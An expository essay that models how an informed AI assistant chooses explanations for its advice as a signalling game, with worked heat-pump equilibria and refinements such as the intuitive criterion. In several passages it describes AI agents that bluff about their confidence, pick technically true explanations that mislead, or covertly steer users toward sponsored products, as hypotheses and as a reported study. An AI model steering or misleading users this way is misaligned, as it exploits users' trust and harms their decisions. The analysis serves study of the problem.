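# Choosing explanations as a signalling game: perfect Bayesian equilibria and their limits

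## Explanations as messages from an informed agent to a user

A signalling game models communication between two parties, one of whom knows something the other does not. The informed party chooses a message. The other party sees it, draws a conclusion and acts, and the outcome for both depends on that act. Economists built such models to study hiring, insurance and the sale of used cars. The models also apply to an agent, human or artificial, that has to explain its advice to a user who knows less than it does.

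Suppose a user asks an AI assistant which of two heat pumps to buy, and the assistant recommends the more expensive one. It knows how strong its evidence is, but the user does not. The assistant may have found independent tests in houses like the user's, or only the manufacturer's brochure and a few reviews. Either way, it can choose among several justifications. It can cite the accurate efficiency rating from the brochure. It can say truthfully that the reviews were good without mentioning that there were only six. It can describe exactly what it found, or it can claim that the pump did better in independent tests even if it has seen none. The user then buys the pump or keeps looking.

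Only the last of these justifications could be a lie, but a true one can also mislead. Asher, Paul and Russell (2020), in *Fair and Adequate Explanations*, describe a woman with an income of €50,000 whom a bank refuses a loan. The bank correctly tells her that she would have got the loan with an income of €100,000, but does not mention that a man with her income would have got it too. Whenever several changes would each have reversed a decision, whoever explains it can pick the change that reveals the least.

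### Why explaining involves selecting

Every explanation leaves something out, so leaving something out cannot be what the bank did wrong. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, drew on more than 250 publications from the social sciences to describe how people explain things to one another. One of his main findings was that people rarely give or expect a complete cause. They pick one or two causes out of a great many. His example is a story about a fatal car accident that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had used in experiments. The story is only a few paragraphs long, but the causal chain behind it has over 20 events and 30 causes.

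The explanation people pick depends on what seems abnormal to them and whose side they take. Kahneman and Tversky gave participants a story in which a teenager drives into Mr Jones on his way home. In one version Mr Jones takes an unusual route, and in another he takes his normal route but leaves work early. Participants were asked to imagine themselves as Mr Jones's family and finish a sentence beginning "if only". They tended to wish away whichever detail was unusual in the version they had read. When participants instead took the part of the teenager's family, they more often changed something the teenager had done.

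Miller adds that explanations are contrastive (people ask why one thing happened rather than another) and social (explainers fit an explanation to what they think the listener already believes). This account covers how the agent chooses an explanation, and a signalling game adds how the user interprets that choice, because the user can also ask why the agent chose this explanation rather than another. If an assistant that had independent test results would surely have mentioned them, a user who is told only the efficiency rating can infer that the assistant has no such results.

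### The game and its equilibrium

*Signalling* (Kreps and Sobel, 1994) gives the standard form of the game. With the agent as the sender and an explanation as the signal, the game runs as follows.

1. Nature, a name for chance, draws a type $t$ from a set $T$ with probability $p(t)$. The type is whatever the agent knows and the user does not. The probabilities $p$ are the user's prior, and both sides know them.
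2. The agent sees $t$ and sends an explanation $m$ from a set $M$.
3. The user sees $m$ but not $t$, and takes an action $a$ from a set $A$.
4. The agent receives the payoff $u(t,m,a)$ and the user receives $v(t,m,a)$.

The agent's strategy $\sigma(m\mid t)$ is the probability that an agent of type $t$ sends explanation $m$. The user's strategy $\alpha(a\mid m)$ is the probability that the user takes action $a$ after seeing $m$. The user's posterior $\mu(t\mid m)$ is the probability that the user assigns to type $t$ after seeing $m$. A perfect Bayesian equilibrium (PBE) is a combination of $\sigma$, $\alpha$ and $\mu$ that meets three conditions.

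The agent's choice must be best for each type, given how the user responds. So $\sigma(m\mid t)>0$ only if $m$ maximises

$$\sum_{a}\alpha(a\mid m)\,u(t,m,a).$$

The user's choice must be best after every explanation, given the user's beliefs. So $\alpha(a\mid m)>0$ only if $a$ maximises

$$\sum_{t}\mu(t\mid m)\,v(t,m,a).$$

And the beliefs must follow from the agent's strategy by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies:

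$$\mu(t\mid m)=\frac{\sigma(m\mid t)\,p(t)}{\sum_{t'}\sigma(m\mid t')\,p(t')}\qquad\text{if the denominator is above zero.}$$

Kreps and Sobel illustrate the rule with a used car that is either good or bad and a seller who may offer a warranty. Suppose three in four cars are good, and that every seller of a good car offers a warranty, as does one in three sellers of a bad car. A warranty then raises the buyer's probability that the car is good from 0.75 to 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × ⅓) = 0.9, while a car without a warranty is certainly bad. The buyer draws both conclusions from how often each type of seller offers a warranty, and needs no view about what a warranty means.

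Bayes' rule gives no belief when no type sends $m$, since the denominator is then zero. PBE lets the user hold any belief in that case, called an off-path belief, but the user must still act sensibly on it. Nash equilibrium doesn't require this, only that neither side could do better by changing its own strategy while the other's stays the same. Kreps and Sobel point out that in a Nash equilibrium the receiver can deter a message by threatening to "blow up the world" on receiving it, because nobody sends the message and the threat is never tested. PBE excludes threats that no belief could justify, but it still allows odd beliefs. Suppose that no assistant ever lists its sources, and that users would take such a list for padding around a weak case. Then no assistant has a reason to list its sources, and no user ever finds out that the suspicion was wrong. Wolitzky (2024), in *Signaling Games*,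 gives this freedom over off-path beliefs as the reason why signalling games often have many equilibria, and why theorists add refinements, extra conditions that rule some of them out.

Equilibria also differ in how much the user learns. In a separating equilibrium, each type sends a different explanation, so the user can infer the type from the message. In a pooling equilibrium, all types send the same explanation, so the user's posterior equals the prior. For example, if assistants with good grounds and assistants with poor grounds all cite the efficiency rating, the citation is accurate and relevant but gives the user no evidence about the grounds. A hybrid equilibrium, which Wolitzky calls semi-separating, lies in between. The car sellers above follow this pattern, since a buyer can infer the seller's type with certainty from a missing warranty but can only revise the probabilities after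 seeing one.

All three conditions depend on the user knowing $\sigma$, that is, how often each type of agent would give each explanation. Without $\sigma$, the user cannot apply Bayes' rule. A user meeting an assistant for the first time may have no idea what $\sigma$ is.

### What a type can be

The type is formally a random variable. It can represent a fact about the world or the case at hand, such as whether the evidence for the heat pump is good. Kreps and Sobel give the example of a car whose quality depends on what happened at the factory, outside the owner's control. The type can also represent a fact about the agent, such as its competence, its aims, or whether it earns a commission on the more expensive pump. A user who suspects a commission will discount whatever the assistant offers as evidence.

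An agent's aims matter because different aims can produce the same behaviour. In *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, Bańka and Chudziak (2026) model a trader who proposes a deal to a risk manager. The trader may want to hedge (offset a risk already taken) or to speculate, and the proposal alone may not show which. A rationale could settle this, but Bańka and Chudziak warn that a rationale nobody checks may become mere persuasion.

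*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) includes both kinds of type in one model. A software engineer works through a series of feature requests with an AI coding agent. For each request, the agent reports high or low confidence, and the engineer either delegates the work for a fee or does it without the agent. One kind of type is a fact about the case: the agent's chance of success, which nature draws anew for each request. The other consists of facts about the agent: its ability, high or low, and its honesty, which stay fixed across requests. An honest agent always reports its true chance of success. A strategic agent reports whatever brings in the most fees over time, and it collects the fee even when the work fails.

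What the engineer learns about the agent's honesty remains useful after a request is done, unlike what they learn about the request itself, so the agent has a reputation to protect. But a failure after a confident report could be due to bad luck, low ability or a bluff, and Arghal and colleagues note that one observation can move the user's beliefs about honesty and about ability in opposite directions. If the engineer does not delegate, there is no outcome to learn from.

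### Where the model comes from

David Lewis described the first signalling games in *Convention* (1969) to explain how words could get their meanings without prior agreement. Lepore and Stone retell his best-known example in *David Lewis on Convention*. The sexton of a Boston church can see whether British troops are coming by land or by sea, and Paul Revere, who cannot, must organise the defence. The sexton hangs one lantern for land and two for sea, though the opposite code would have worked equally well. In Lepore and Stone's version, each man scores 1 if both use the same code and 0 otherwise, so there are two equilibria and the payoffs favour neither. The lanterns mean what they do because each man expects the other to use the same code.

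Lewis's two players have the same interests, which Lepore and Stone regard as a limit of the account. They argue that when interests diverge, senders have reason to hide information or send unreliable signals, and what a signal conveys no longer matches its intuitive meaning.

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) starts from diverging interests between applicants and employers. Every applicant wants a high wage and would claim to be able, so an employer looks for something that the less able would find too expensive to imitate. In Spence's numerical example, less able workers are worth 1 to the employer and more able workers are worth 2. Education does not affect their productivity, but an amount $y$ of it costs the less able $y$ and the more able $y/2$. Suppose the employer believes that anyone with at least $y^*$ of education is worth 2 and that everyone else is worth 1, and pays accordingly.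 Less able workers skip education if $1 > 2 - y^*$, and more able workers acquire it if $2 - y^*/2 > 1$. Both inequalities hold for any $y^*$ between 1 and 2. Spence calls such beliefs self-confirming because they lead workers to behave in the way the employer expects.

Spence's example has infinitely many of these equilibria, one for each $y^*$ in the range. Those with a higher $y^*$ cost able workers more without giving the employer more information. The signal works only because its cost falls as ability rises; if education cost everyone the same, everyone would buy the same amount. An explanation could work the same way if an agent with good grounds could produce a detailed, coherent justification more easily than one without, but it is far from obvious that this holds for a fluent language model. In 1982, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel studied costless messages and found that less information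 gets through as the two sides' interests diverge.

The use of signalling games to study explanations of a machine's decisions is more recent. Asher and colleagues argue that the party explaining and the party asking both have strategies that exploit what they know about each other, and they call signalling games a natural framework for this. In the standard game the hidden type belongs to the sender, but here it is the explainer's picture of the user, including what the user believes and which of those beliefs the decision upset.

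They then build a different game, without signalling, for an agent that may want to hide a good explanation, such as the bank. The user wins by finding a set of explanations that clears up what puzzled her and exposes any bias. If she can only ask for another explanation, the bank can keep offering irrelevant ones, and in the worst case the number she must work through grows exponentially. If she can also ask about particular features, the search is still hard. But if she can propose her own account of the decision, and the bank must correct or complete it, the number of moves grows only in proportion to the size of the answer. These results compare rules for questioning the agent. Because the game has no prior or posterior, they don't show what a sensible user should conclude from an explanation before she asks anything further.

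### Three views of the same choice

On the strategic view, when the assistant with only a brochure and six reviews explains its advice, it is making a move in a signalling game. It gives whatever explanation leads the user to the action it prefers, and the user, knowing this, considers which types of agent would have said the same. Citing the efficiency rating therefore won't persuade the user if every assistant would have cited it.

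On the cooperative view, the assistant tells the user what would most improve the decision, here presumably that the evidence is thin, and the user takes the words at face value. The assistant's role is close to that of Lewis's sexton, except that the assistant speaks a language whose meanings are already settled.

In the design view, somebody, perhaps the developer, fixes a rule for what the agent will say in each kind of case before anyone knows which case will come up. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) takes this view, treating an explanation as a function of the data a model received and the prediction it made, meant to improve the performance of the person deciding. Game theory models this as Bayesian persuasion, in which the sender commits to a rule for disclosing information before learning the type. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) places Bayesian persuasion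 and signalling games on one spectrum of models of how people and AI systems communicate. A rule might require the assistant to state the number and kind of its sources every time. The assistant with six reviews would then have to mention all six, even when citing the efficiency rating would have persuaded the user to buy the pump. The user can rely on the rule only to the extent that something makes the assistant follow it.

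## The strategic view: a worked game of two explanations

On the strategic view, the user should ask why an agent with an interest in the outcome chose this explanation over another. A game with two types and two explanations is enough to show what the user can learn by asking this, and when they can learn nothing.

### Why the user should ask

Agents do sometimes have aims of their own. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book, some from an ordinary search page and others in conversation with a chatbot. The researchers had picked a fifth of the books at random to count as sponsored. When the search page ranked those books near the top, 22.4% of participants chose one. When the chatbot had instructions to promote them, 61.2% did, and fewer than one in four of those participants noticed any steering. Because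 the sponsored books were picked at random, the chatbot's promotion of a book was poor evidence that the book was better than the others.

A true explanation can serve such aims too, as the bank's did when it refused the loan. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, call such a setting adversarial, in contrast to cooperative ones such as debugging a model. They argue that the usual methods for explaining a single decision of a complex model leave the explainer so much freedom that nobody can detect a self-serving choice, and conclude that such explanations are pointless or even harmful in adversarial settings. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) warns that a respectable-looking reason for an unjustifiable decision can nudge people not to contest it.

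That conclusion goes further than the strategic view does. Even a self-serving choice of explanation is informative if an agent with bad advice would have chosen differently. Bayes' rule makes this plain when written in odds. For a recommendation that is either sound or flawed, with prior probability $p$ of being sound,

$$\frac{\mu(\text{sound}\mid m)}{\mu(\text{flawed}\mid m)}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{\sigma(m\mid\text{sound})}{\sigma(m\mid\text{flawed})}.$$

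The last fraction measures all the evidence in explanation $m$. When that fraction is 1, as it is for an efficiency rating that every assistant would cite, the explanation should not change the user's confidence, however long, clear or accurate it is.

People who take explanations at face value skip this step. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) reports that longer explanations made participants more confident in a model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, both correct and incorrect.

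A historian reading royal propaganda shouldn't do that. *The Tiglath Pileser principle and models of persuasion* (Conradie, Manoorkar and colleagues, 2026) formalises a rule that Baruch Halpern, a historian of the Bible, took from the annals of the Assyrian king Tiglath-Pileser. Those annals present the burning of one grain field as the conquest of all the land beyond it. Halpern's rule is to ask what is the least the king could have done and still have made the claim. In the formal version, the listener lists every state of the world in which this speaker might have made this claim, and concludes that the true state is on the list. This is Bayes' rule without the probabilities, since it eliminates the states that don't fit the message but doesn't rank the rest.

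The rule works for the annals because a king could not invent a campaign before an audience that knew something of the events. Without some such constraint, any speaker could make any claim, and the listener could rule nothing out. Conradie and colleagues add that a speaker who knows how the listener discounts claims can exploit that too, as a conjurer does by letting the audience believe they have spotted the trick.

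### The recommendation example

In this game, the constraint is a cost. An agent recommends the more expensive of two heat pumps. With probability $p$ the recommendation is sound, meaning that this pump is the better buy for this user, and otherwise it is flawed. The agent knows which. It can give a brief explanation, that the pump has the better efficiency rating, or a detailed one, which works out the heat loss of the user's house, both pumps' running costs and how many years it would take to recover the price difference. The user then follows or declines the recommendation.

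The user gets 1 for following a sound recommendation, −1 for following a flawed one, and 0 for declining. The agent gets 1 if the user follows, minus the effort of its explanation. A brief explanation takes no effort. A detailed one takes 0.2 when the recommendation is sound, because supporting figures are easy to find, and 1.2 when it is flawed, because the agent must find figures that favour the wrong pump and agree with one another.

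| Recommendation and explanation | If the user follows | If the user declines |
|---|---|---|
| Sound, brief | agent 1, user 1 | agent 0, user 0 |
| Sound, detailed | agent 0.8, user 1 | agent −0.2, user 0 |
| Flawed, brief | agent 1, user −1 | agent 0, user 0 |
| Flawed, detailed | agent −0.2, user −1 | agent −1.2, user 0 |

If $\mu$ is the user's posterior probability that the recommendation is sound, the expected payoff from following it is $\mu-(1-\mu)=2\mu-1$. So the user follows when $\mu$ is above one half, declines when it is below, and is indifferent at one half.

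Battigalli (2025), in *Signaling Games and Equilibrium*, solves such games case by case. Each case assumes how the user responds to each explanation, and from this we work out what each type of agent would send. We keep the case only if Bayes' rule allows beliefs that make the user's responses optimal. In this game, an agent with a flawed recommendation (from here on a "flawed agent", and likewise a "sound agent") never gives detail, because detail would bring it −0.2 even if the user were certain to follow, whereas brevity brings it at least 0. The agent's strategy therefore depends only on how often a sound agent gives detail.

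### A user inclined to follow

Let $p=0.6$. With no explanation at all, this user would follow the recommendation and expect to gain 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.

The first case is a user who follows detailed explanations and declines brief ones. The sound agent gives detail, which earns it 0.8, whereas being brief would earn 0. The flawed agent is brief and earns 0, whereas giving detail would earn −0.2. The user's posterior that the agent is sound is therefore 1 after a detailed explanation and 0 after a brief one. The user would give up a sure gain of 1 by declining after a detailed explanation, and would take a sure loss of 1 by following a brief one. Nobody gains by deviating, so this is a separating equilibrium. The user follows all the sound advice and none of the flawed advice, for an expected payoff of 0.6, the same as if the user knew the agent's type.

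Both explanations occur in this equilibrium, so there are no off-path beliefs to specify. Rasmusen (2005), in *Signalling*, makes the same point about a version of Spence's job market. Rasmusen also considers an able worker who skips education and simply claims to have high ability. Employers don't believe the claim and pay the low wage. A sound agent that gives the brief explanation and promises that the details would support it does no better than this worker, since a flawed agent could make the same promise.

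Now suppose the user follows brief explanations. Both types give brief explanations and get 1. The user's posterior after a brief explanation stays at 0.6, so the user expects 0.2 from following and 0 from declining. Switching to detail would give the sound agent at most 0.8 and the flawed agent at most −0.2, so neither gains by switching. This pooling equilibrium therefore holds whatever the user would believe about an agent that gave detail.

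The hybrid equilibrium takes a little algebra. Let the sound agent give detail with probability $d$, somewhere between 0 and 1. It will mix like this only if detail and brevity pay it the same. Detail brings 0.8, because only sound agents give it and the user follows. So the user must follow a brief explanation with probability 0.8. But the user will mix only when indifferent, which requires a posterior of one half after a brief explanation:

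$$\frac{0.6(1-d)}{0.6(1-d)+0.4}=\frac12,\qquad\text{so}\qquad d=\frac13.$$

The sound agent gives a detailed explanation one time in three. The flawed agent gets 0.8 from a brief explanation and would get −0.2 from a detailed one, so it stays brief. The user can't do better than to follow a detailed explanation, and every choice after a brief one is worth 0 to them.

Out of 100 recommendations in the hybrid equilibrium, 20 are sound and detailed, 40 are sound and brief, and 40 are flawed and brief. The user follows the 20 detailed ones and, on average, 32 from each group of 40. The gains and losses on the brief ones cancel, leaving a total payoff of 20, or 0.2 per recommendation. The user would get the same payoff with no explanations, by following every recommendation. The detailed explanations do prove that the advice is sound, but this information doesn't make the user better off. Both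 types of agent get 0.8, whereas pooling would have given them 1.

The hybrid equilibrium is unlikely to describe lasting behaviour. If sound agents gave detail slightly more often than one time in three, the posterior after a brief explanation would drop below one half, users would decline every brief explanation, and sound agents would always give detail. If they gave it slightly less often, users would follow every brief explanation and no agent would give detail. The same reasoning rules out a fourth kind of equilibrium at $p=0.6$, because any $d$ above one third leads to separation and any $d$ below it leads to pooling.

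The user does best in the separating equilibrium, and both types of agent do best in the pooling one. Even the sound agent prefers pooling, because the user would follow its advice anyway and giving detail only lowers its payoff by 0.2. Spence found a similar result for workers. If half of them are less able, an employer who can't tell them apart pays everyone 1.5, and able workers who must buy education to stand out end up with less than that. Unlike education in Spence's model, detail does some good here, because it saves the user from bad advice 40 times in 100.

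### A user inclined to decline

Now let $p=0.4$, so that without an explanation the user would decline. The separating equilibrium still holds, because none of the checks above depended on $p$. The sound agent gives detail and gets 0.8, the flawed agent is brief and gets 0, and the user follows the recommendation only when the explanation is detailed. The user's expected payoff falls to 0.4 because fewer recommendations are sound.

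Pooling on the brief explanation is also still possible. The posterior after a brief explanation is 0.4, so the user declines, and the user and both types of agent get 0. The flawed agent can't gain by giving detail, because detail lowers its payoff by 1.2 and would leave it below zero even if the user followed. The sound agent would get 0.8 if it gave detail and the user followed, so it stays brief only if the user would distrust a detailed explanation and decline.

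A sound agent's payoff from giving detail is the probability that the user follows, minus 0.2, so it stays brief only if that probability is at most 0.2. The user will follow that rarely only if, after a detailed explanation, they give the agent at most a one-half probability of being sound. Bayes' rule allows this belief because no agent gives detail in this equilibrium. Battigalli's own example has the same structure, and pooling there also requires the receiver to assign the better type a probability of at most one half after a message that nobody sends.

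The user's suspicion that a detailed case came from a flawed agent is hard to justify, because such an agent would lose by giving detail even if the user believed every word. The intuitive criterion, a refinement covered in the next section, turns this objection into a formal test.

The user's suspicion can still be correct if even a few agents give detailed explanations indiscriminately. Rasmusen avoids choosing beliefs arbitrarily by supposing that one worker in a thousand gets a free education, regardless of ability. Similarly, suppose that one agent in a thousand explains everything in detail, with no reduction in its payoff, whether its advice is sound or flawed. If all the others are brief, every detailed explanation comes from one of these long-winded agents, so the user's posterior after seeing one stays at 0.4 and the user is right to decline. An ordinary sound agent that tried detail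 would look the same as the long-winded agents and get −0.2.

A hybrid equilibrium can't exist at $p=0.4$. Flawed agents are always brief, so a brief explanation can't raise the posterior above 0.4, and the user always declines it. The sound agent would mix only if it were indifferent between brevity and detail, but brevity gives it 0 and detail gives it 0.8.

| Prior $p$ | Equilibrium | Sound agent gives | Flawed agent gives | User follows brief? | User follows detail? | User's payoff | Sound agent's payoff | Flawed agent's payoff |
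|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Separating | detail | brief | no | yes | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0.6 | Pooling on brief | brief | brief | yes | either | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | Hybrid | detail one time in three | brief | with probability 0.8 | yes | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.4 | Separating | detail | brief | no | yes | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0.4 | Pooling on brief | brief | brief | no | no, from suspicion | 0 | 0 | 0 |

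The sound agent would rather not explain itself to a trusting user, but with a sceptical user it gains 0.8 from an equilibrium in which detail increases trust. At $p=0.4$ the flawed agent gets a payoff of zero in both equilibria, so no one is worse off if users stop being suspicious of detail.

### How much the stakes matter

For the separating equilibrium to hold, detail must cost the sound agent less than that agent gains when the user follows, and cost the flawed agent more than the flawed agent gains. It isn't enough for detail to cost the flawed agent more than the sound one. Spence shows this with an example in which education comes only in amounts of one unit or three. One unit costs too little to deter the less able, and three units cost the able more than they would gain, so education separates nobody, even though it always costs the able half as much as the less able.

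Raising the stakes can make imitation worthwhile, just as lowering the costs can. In Rasmusen's version, education costs a less able worker 4. That deters imitation when the able earn 5.5 and the less able 2, but not when the able earn 12. Likewise, if a commission made the user's purchase worth 2 to the agent, a flawed agent could produce a detailed case at a cost of 1.2, win the sale and still gain 0.8, so the separating equilibrium would no longer exist. A user should therefore give less weight to the same detailed calculation from an agent with more to gain, even after finding no error in it.

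### The same words in different equilibria

At $p=0.6$, the brief explanation is the same true sentence about the efficiency rating in all three equilibria. A user who hears it should put the chance that the advice is sound at 0 in the separating equilibrium, 0.5 in the hybrid one and 0.6 in the pooling one, because the set of agents who would say it differs. What the user can infer from an explanation therefore depends on who would give it as well as on its words. The words still matter because the detailed case contains many figures that have to agree, which makes it hard to build for the wrong pump.

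For the same reason, a regulator couldn't secure the separating equilibrium by requiring detail every time. If flawed agents had to supply it too and could not withdraw the recommendation, the user would see detail in every case and learn nothing from it. *Regulating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers* challenges the case for compulsory transparency with a different model, in which two competing firms choose how deeply to explain their systems' decisions. In that model, partial explanations can be an equilibrium without regulation, and requiring full ones does not always benefit consumers.

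The payoffs alone don't determine whether agents and users end up separating or pooling, but experience might. *Position: Uncertainty is a Strategic Signal in Human–AI Decision Making* (2026) argues that the way a system displays its uncertainty shapes, over repeated use, when people accept its answers and when they check them. In a pilot with 180 participants, a mechanism designed on this principle led people to check more and to accept far fewer wrong answers without checking. This is encouraging evidence that a well-chosen signal can help, though people may learn to check after a warning without considering why the system gave it.

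Habits learned with one set of agents can also mislead a user who meets another. Suppose a user at $p=0.6$ is used to agents that give detail whenever their advice is sound, and now meets agents that are brief with everyone. This user declines every recommendation and gets 0, though following them all would have given 0.2. A user with the opposite history follows every recommendation and gets 0.2, though following only those explained in detail would have given 0.6.

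## When an equilibrium exists and when it is the only one

The recommendation example has three equilibria when the user's prior is 0.6 and two when it is 0.4. The number also depends on the payoffs and can fall to one, but at least one equilibrium always exists if both sides are allowed to choose at random.

### Why a finite game always has an equilibrium

Every finite signalling game, meaning one with finitely many types, explanations and actions, has a PBE. David Kreps and Robert Wilson proved in 1982 that such a game always has a sequential equilibrium, and every sequential equilibrium is also a PBE. *A belief-based approach to signaling* (Koessler, Laclau and Tomala, 2025) uses their result to show that a PBE exists.

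1. Require every type to send every explanation with some small probability, say at least one in a thousand. No explanation is then off the path, so Bayes' rule gives the user a belief after each one.
2. Look for strategies in this restricted game that are best replies to each other. A fixed-point theorem, the tool John Nash used in his own existence proof, guarantees that there are some. It needs mixed strategies because probabilities can change gradually. A pure strategy can only jump from one explanation to another, and the jump can skip the point where the two sides' choices would have fitted together.
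3. Let the required probability shrink to zero. The strategies and beliefs are finite lists of probabilities, so along some sequence they settle down to a limit. Expected payoffs change smoothly with the probabilities, so each side's choices are still best in the limit, and the limiting beliefs still obey Bayes' rule wherever it applies.

The compulsory explanations have the same effect as the long-winded agents in the recommendation example, who ensured that users sometimes saw a detailed case.

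The last step can fail when explanations vary continuously. Suppose an explanation can have any length, and that along the sequence the sound agent always writes slightly more than the flawed one, by an ever smaller margin. In the limit both write the same amount, so the user can no longer respond to them differently, which is what kept the agents to their strategies. In 1996 Alejandro Manelli gave examples of signalling games with continuous signals that have no PBE at all. He also showed that letting the sender attach a free message to the costly signal solves the problem. Koessler and colleagues show that as many free messages as types are enough, provided that there are finitely many types, payoffs are continuous, and the sets of signals and actions are closed and bounded (or the equivalent in more abstract spaces). With two types, sound and flawed, a choice between two extra words would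 be enough. An agent that explains itself in language can always add a word, so this failure probably matters little for explanations.

The same paper gives an upper limit on the number of explanations an equilibrium needs. If the agent's types get certain payoffs in one equilibrium, they can get the same payoffs in an equilibrium that uses no more combinations of signal and free message than there are types. With two types, two combinations are enough. The user's responses to the unused explanations must still keep the agent from switching to them.

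### A game with no pure equilibrium

A game with an equilibrium in mixed strategies may not have one in which everyone makes a definite choice. The recommendation example at $p=0.4$ can show this with two numbers changed. The developer now rewards explanations whose figures hold up, so giving detail brings the sound agent a gain of 0.1 whatever the user does. The flawed agent has become better at finding convenient figures, so giving detail directly lowers its payoff by 0.5 instead of 1.2. Brief explanations still don't directly change either agent's payoff, and the user's payoffs are unchanged.

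The two types have four ways to choose an explanation without mixing, and each gives one type a reason to switch.

| Sound agent gives | Flawed agent gives | User's best response | Who switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| detail | detail | declines detail (posterior 0.4) | flawed agent: −0.5 from detail, at least 0 from brevity |
| detail | brief | follows detail, declines brief | flawed agent: 0 from brevity, 0.5 from detail |
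| brief | brief | declines brief (posterior 0.4) | sound agent: 0 from brevity, at least 0.1 from detail |
| brief | detail | follows brief, declines detail | flawed agent: −0.5 from detail, 1 from brevity |

So at least one side must mix. Let $f$ be the probability that the flawed agent gives detail, and $r$ the probability that the user follows a detailed explanation.

The flawed agent can't always be brief in equilibrium. If it were, a brief explanation would never raise the posterior above 0.4, so the user would decline it. The sound agent would then get 0 from a brief explanation and at least 0.1 from a detailed one, so it would always give detail. This is the case in the second row of the table, which is not an equilibrium.

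So the flawed agent gives detail at least some of the time, and its payoff from detail must be at least its payoff from brevity. The sound agent's payoff from detail is 0.6 higher than the flawed agent's, and their payoffs from brevity are equal, so the sound agent strictly prefers detail and always gives it. The flawed agent cannot always give detail as well, because that is the case in the first row, which also fails. Hence $f$ lies strictly between 0 and 1.

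Only flawed agents are now ever brief, so the user declines every brief explanation and the flawed agent gets 0 from it. It will mix only if detail also brings 0, which means $r-0.5=0$ and $r=\tfrac12$. The user will mix only at a posterior of one half:

$$\frac{0.4}{0.4+0.6f}=\frac12,\qquad\text{so}\qquad f=\frac23.$$

This is the game's only PBE. Out of 100 recommendations, 40 are sound and detailed, 40 are flawed and detailed, and 20 are flawed and brief. The user follows half of the detailed ones, 20 sound and 20 flawed, so the gains and losses cancel and the user's expected payoff is 0. This is the same payoff as if the agent gave no explanations and the user declined everything.

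The explanations carry information. A brief one proves that the advice is flawed, but this user would have declined it anyway. A detailed one raises the probability that the advice is sound from 0.4 to 0.5, which only makes the user indifferent between accepting and declining it. The sound agent gets the whole benefit, ending up with 0.6 while the flawed agent gets 0. An equilibrium can therefore be unique and still be useless to the user.

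Koessler and colleagues find the same pattern in what they call intimidation games. A plaintiff with a strong or a weak case can drop it or press on. If the plaintiff presses on, the defendant can settle or go to court. If strong cases are rare enough, there is no pooling equilibrium. In equilibrium, plaintiffs with strong cases always press on, those with weak cases sometimes do, and the defendant sometimes settles. If we treat a brief explanation as dropping the case, the game above is an intimidation game, and their formula gives the same payoffs of 0.6 and 0.

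### Why there are usually several

Most signalling games in the literature have too many equilibria, partly because off-path beliefs are unrestricted. Kreps and Sobel describe a general way to exploit this, in which the receiver "threatens with beliefs". The user assumes that any unexpected explanation comes from the worst type and responds accordingly, so no type sends one. This can sustain almost any pattern of explanations, including the pooling equilibrium at $p=0.4$ in the original recommendation example. Moving from PBE to sequential equilibrium doesn't help, because the two are equivalent in signalling games.

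The other cause is that the agents' habits and the users' expectations support each other. At $p=0.6$, this sustains both the pooling equilibrium and the separating one. Neither depends on off-path beliefs, the beliefs users would form after an unexpected explanation, so restricting those beliefs cannot eliminate either one.

### The intuitive criterion

The best-known refinement, the intuitive criterion, deals with the first cause. It requires a user who sees an unexpected explanation to believe that it came from a type that could possibly gain from giving it. Sanford Grossman used the idea informally in 1981, and In-Koo Cho and David Kreps named it and defined it formally in 1987.

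Take an equilibrium in which type $t$ gets $u^*(t)$, and an explanation $m$ that no type sends in it. Write $BR(m,S)$ for the set of actions that are best for the user after $m$ under some belief that puts all its weight on types in $S$. The test then has two steps, given here as in Zeng (2025), in *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games*. The first collects the types that could do at least as well as in equilibrium if the user responded in the way most favourable to them:

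$$D(m)=\Big\{t:\ \max_{a\in BR(m,T)}u(t,m,a)\ \ge\ u^*(t)\Big\}.$$

The second assumes that the user believes $m$ came from a type in $D(m)$. The equilibrium fails if some type in $D(m)$ would then be sure to gain, even under the user's least favourable response:

$$\min_{a\in BR(m,D(m))}u(t,m,a)\ >\ u^*(t)\quad\text{for some }t\in D(m).$$

In the original game at $p=0.4$, only the sound agent could gain by leaving the pooling equilibrium, so $D(\text{detail})$ contains only the sound type. A user who believes that detail comes from a sound agent follows it, and the sound agent gets 0.8 instead of 0, so the pooling equilibrium fails the test. The only other equilibrium at this prior is the separating one, which remains because it has no off-path explanations to test.

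At $p=0.6$ neither type could gain by leaving the pooling equilibrium, so $D(\text{detail})$ is empty and the pooling equilibrium passes the criterion. The separating and hybrid equilibria also pass, because both explanations are used in them.

The criterion thus has no effect here when the user is trusting, because the user already follows every recommendation and a sound agent can't do better than that. In Spence's model, an able worker in a pooling equilibrium could always gain by being recognised as able. Zeng assumes that employers compete for workers and so pay each one what they expect that worker to be worth. If one worker in ten is worth 1, the rest are worth 2, and nobody buys education, everyone earns 1.9. Buying 0.15 units of education would cost an able worker 0.075 and a less able worker 0.15. Even at the top wage of 2, a less able worker would end up with 1.85, which is less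 than 1.9, while an able one would end up with 1.925. Since only an able worker could gain, the criterion requires the employer to believe that a worker who buys this much education is able, and the pooling equilibrium fails. The same argument works however rare the less able are.

### D1 and the least costly separation

The intuitive criterion rules out a type only when that type could not gain under any reasonable response. When two types could both gain, it often rules out neither, even if one could gain much more easily. D1, a stronger refinement also from the 1980s, compares the two. Under D1, the user should rule out type $t$ after an unexpected explanation if another type would strictly gain under every response at which $t$ would gain or break even.

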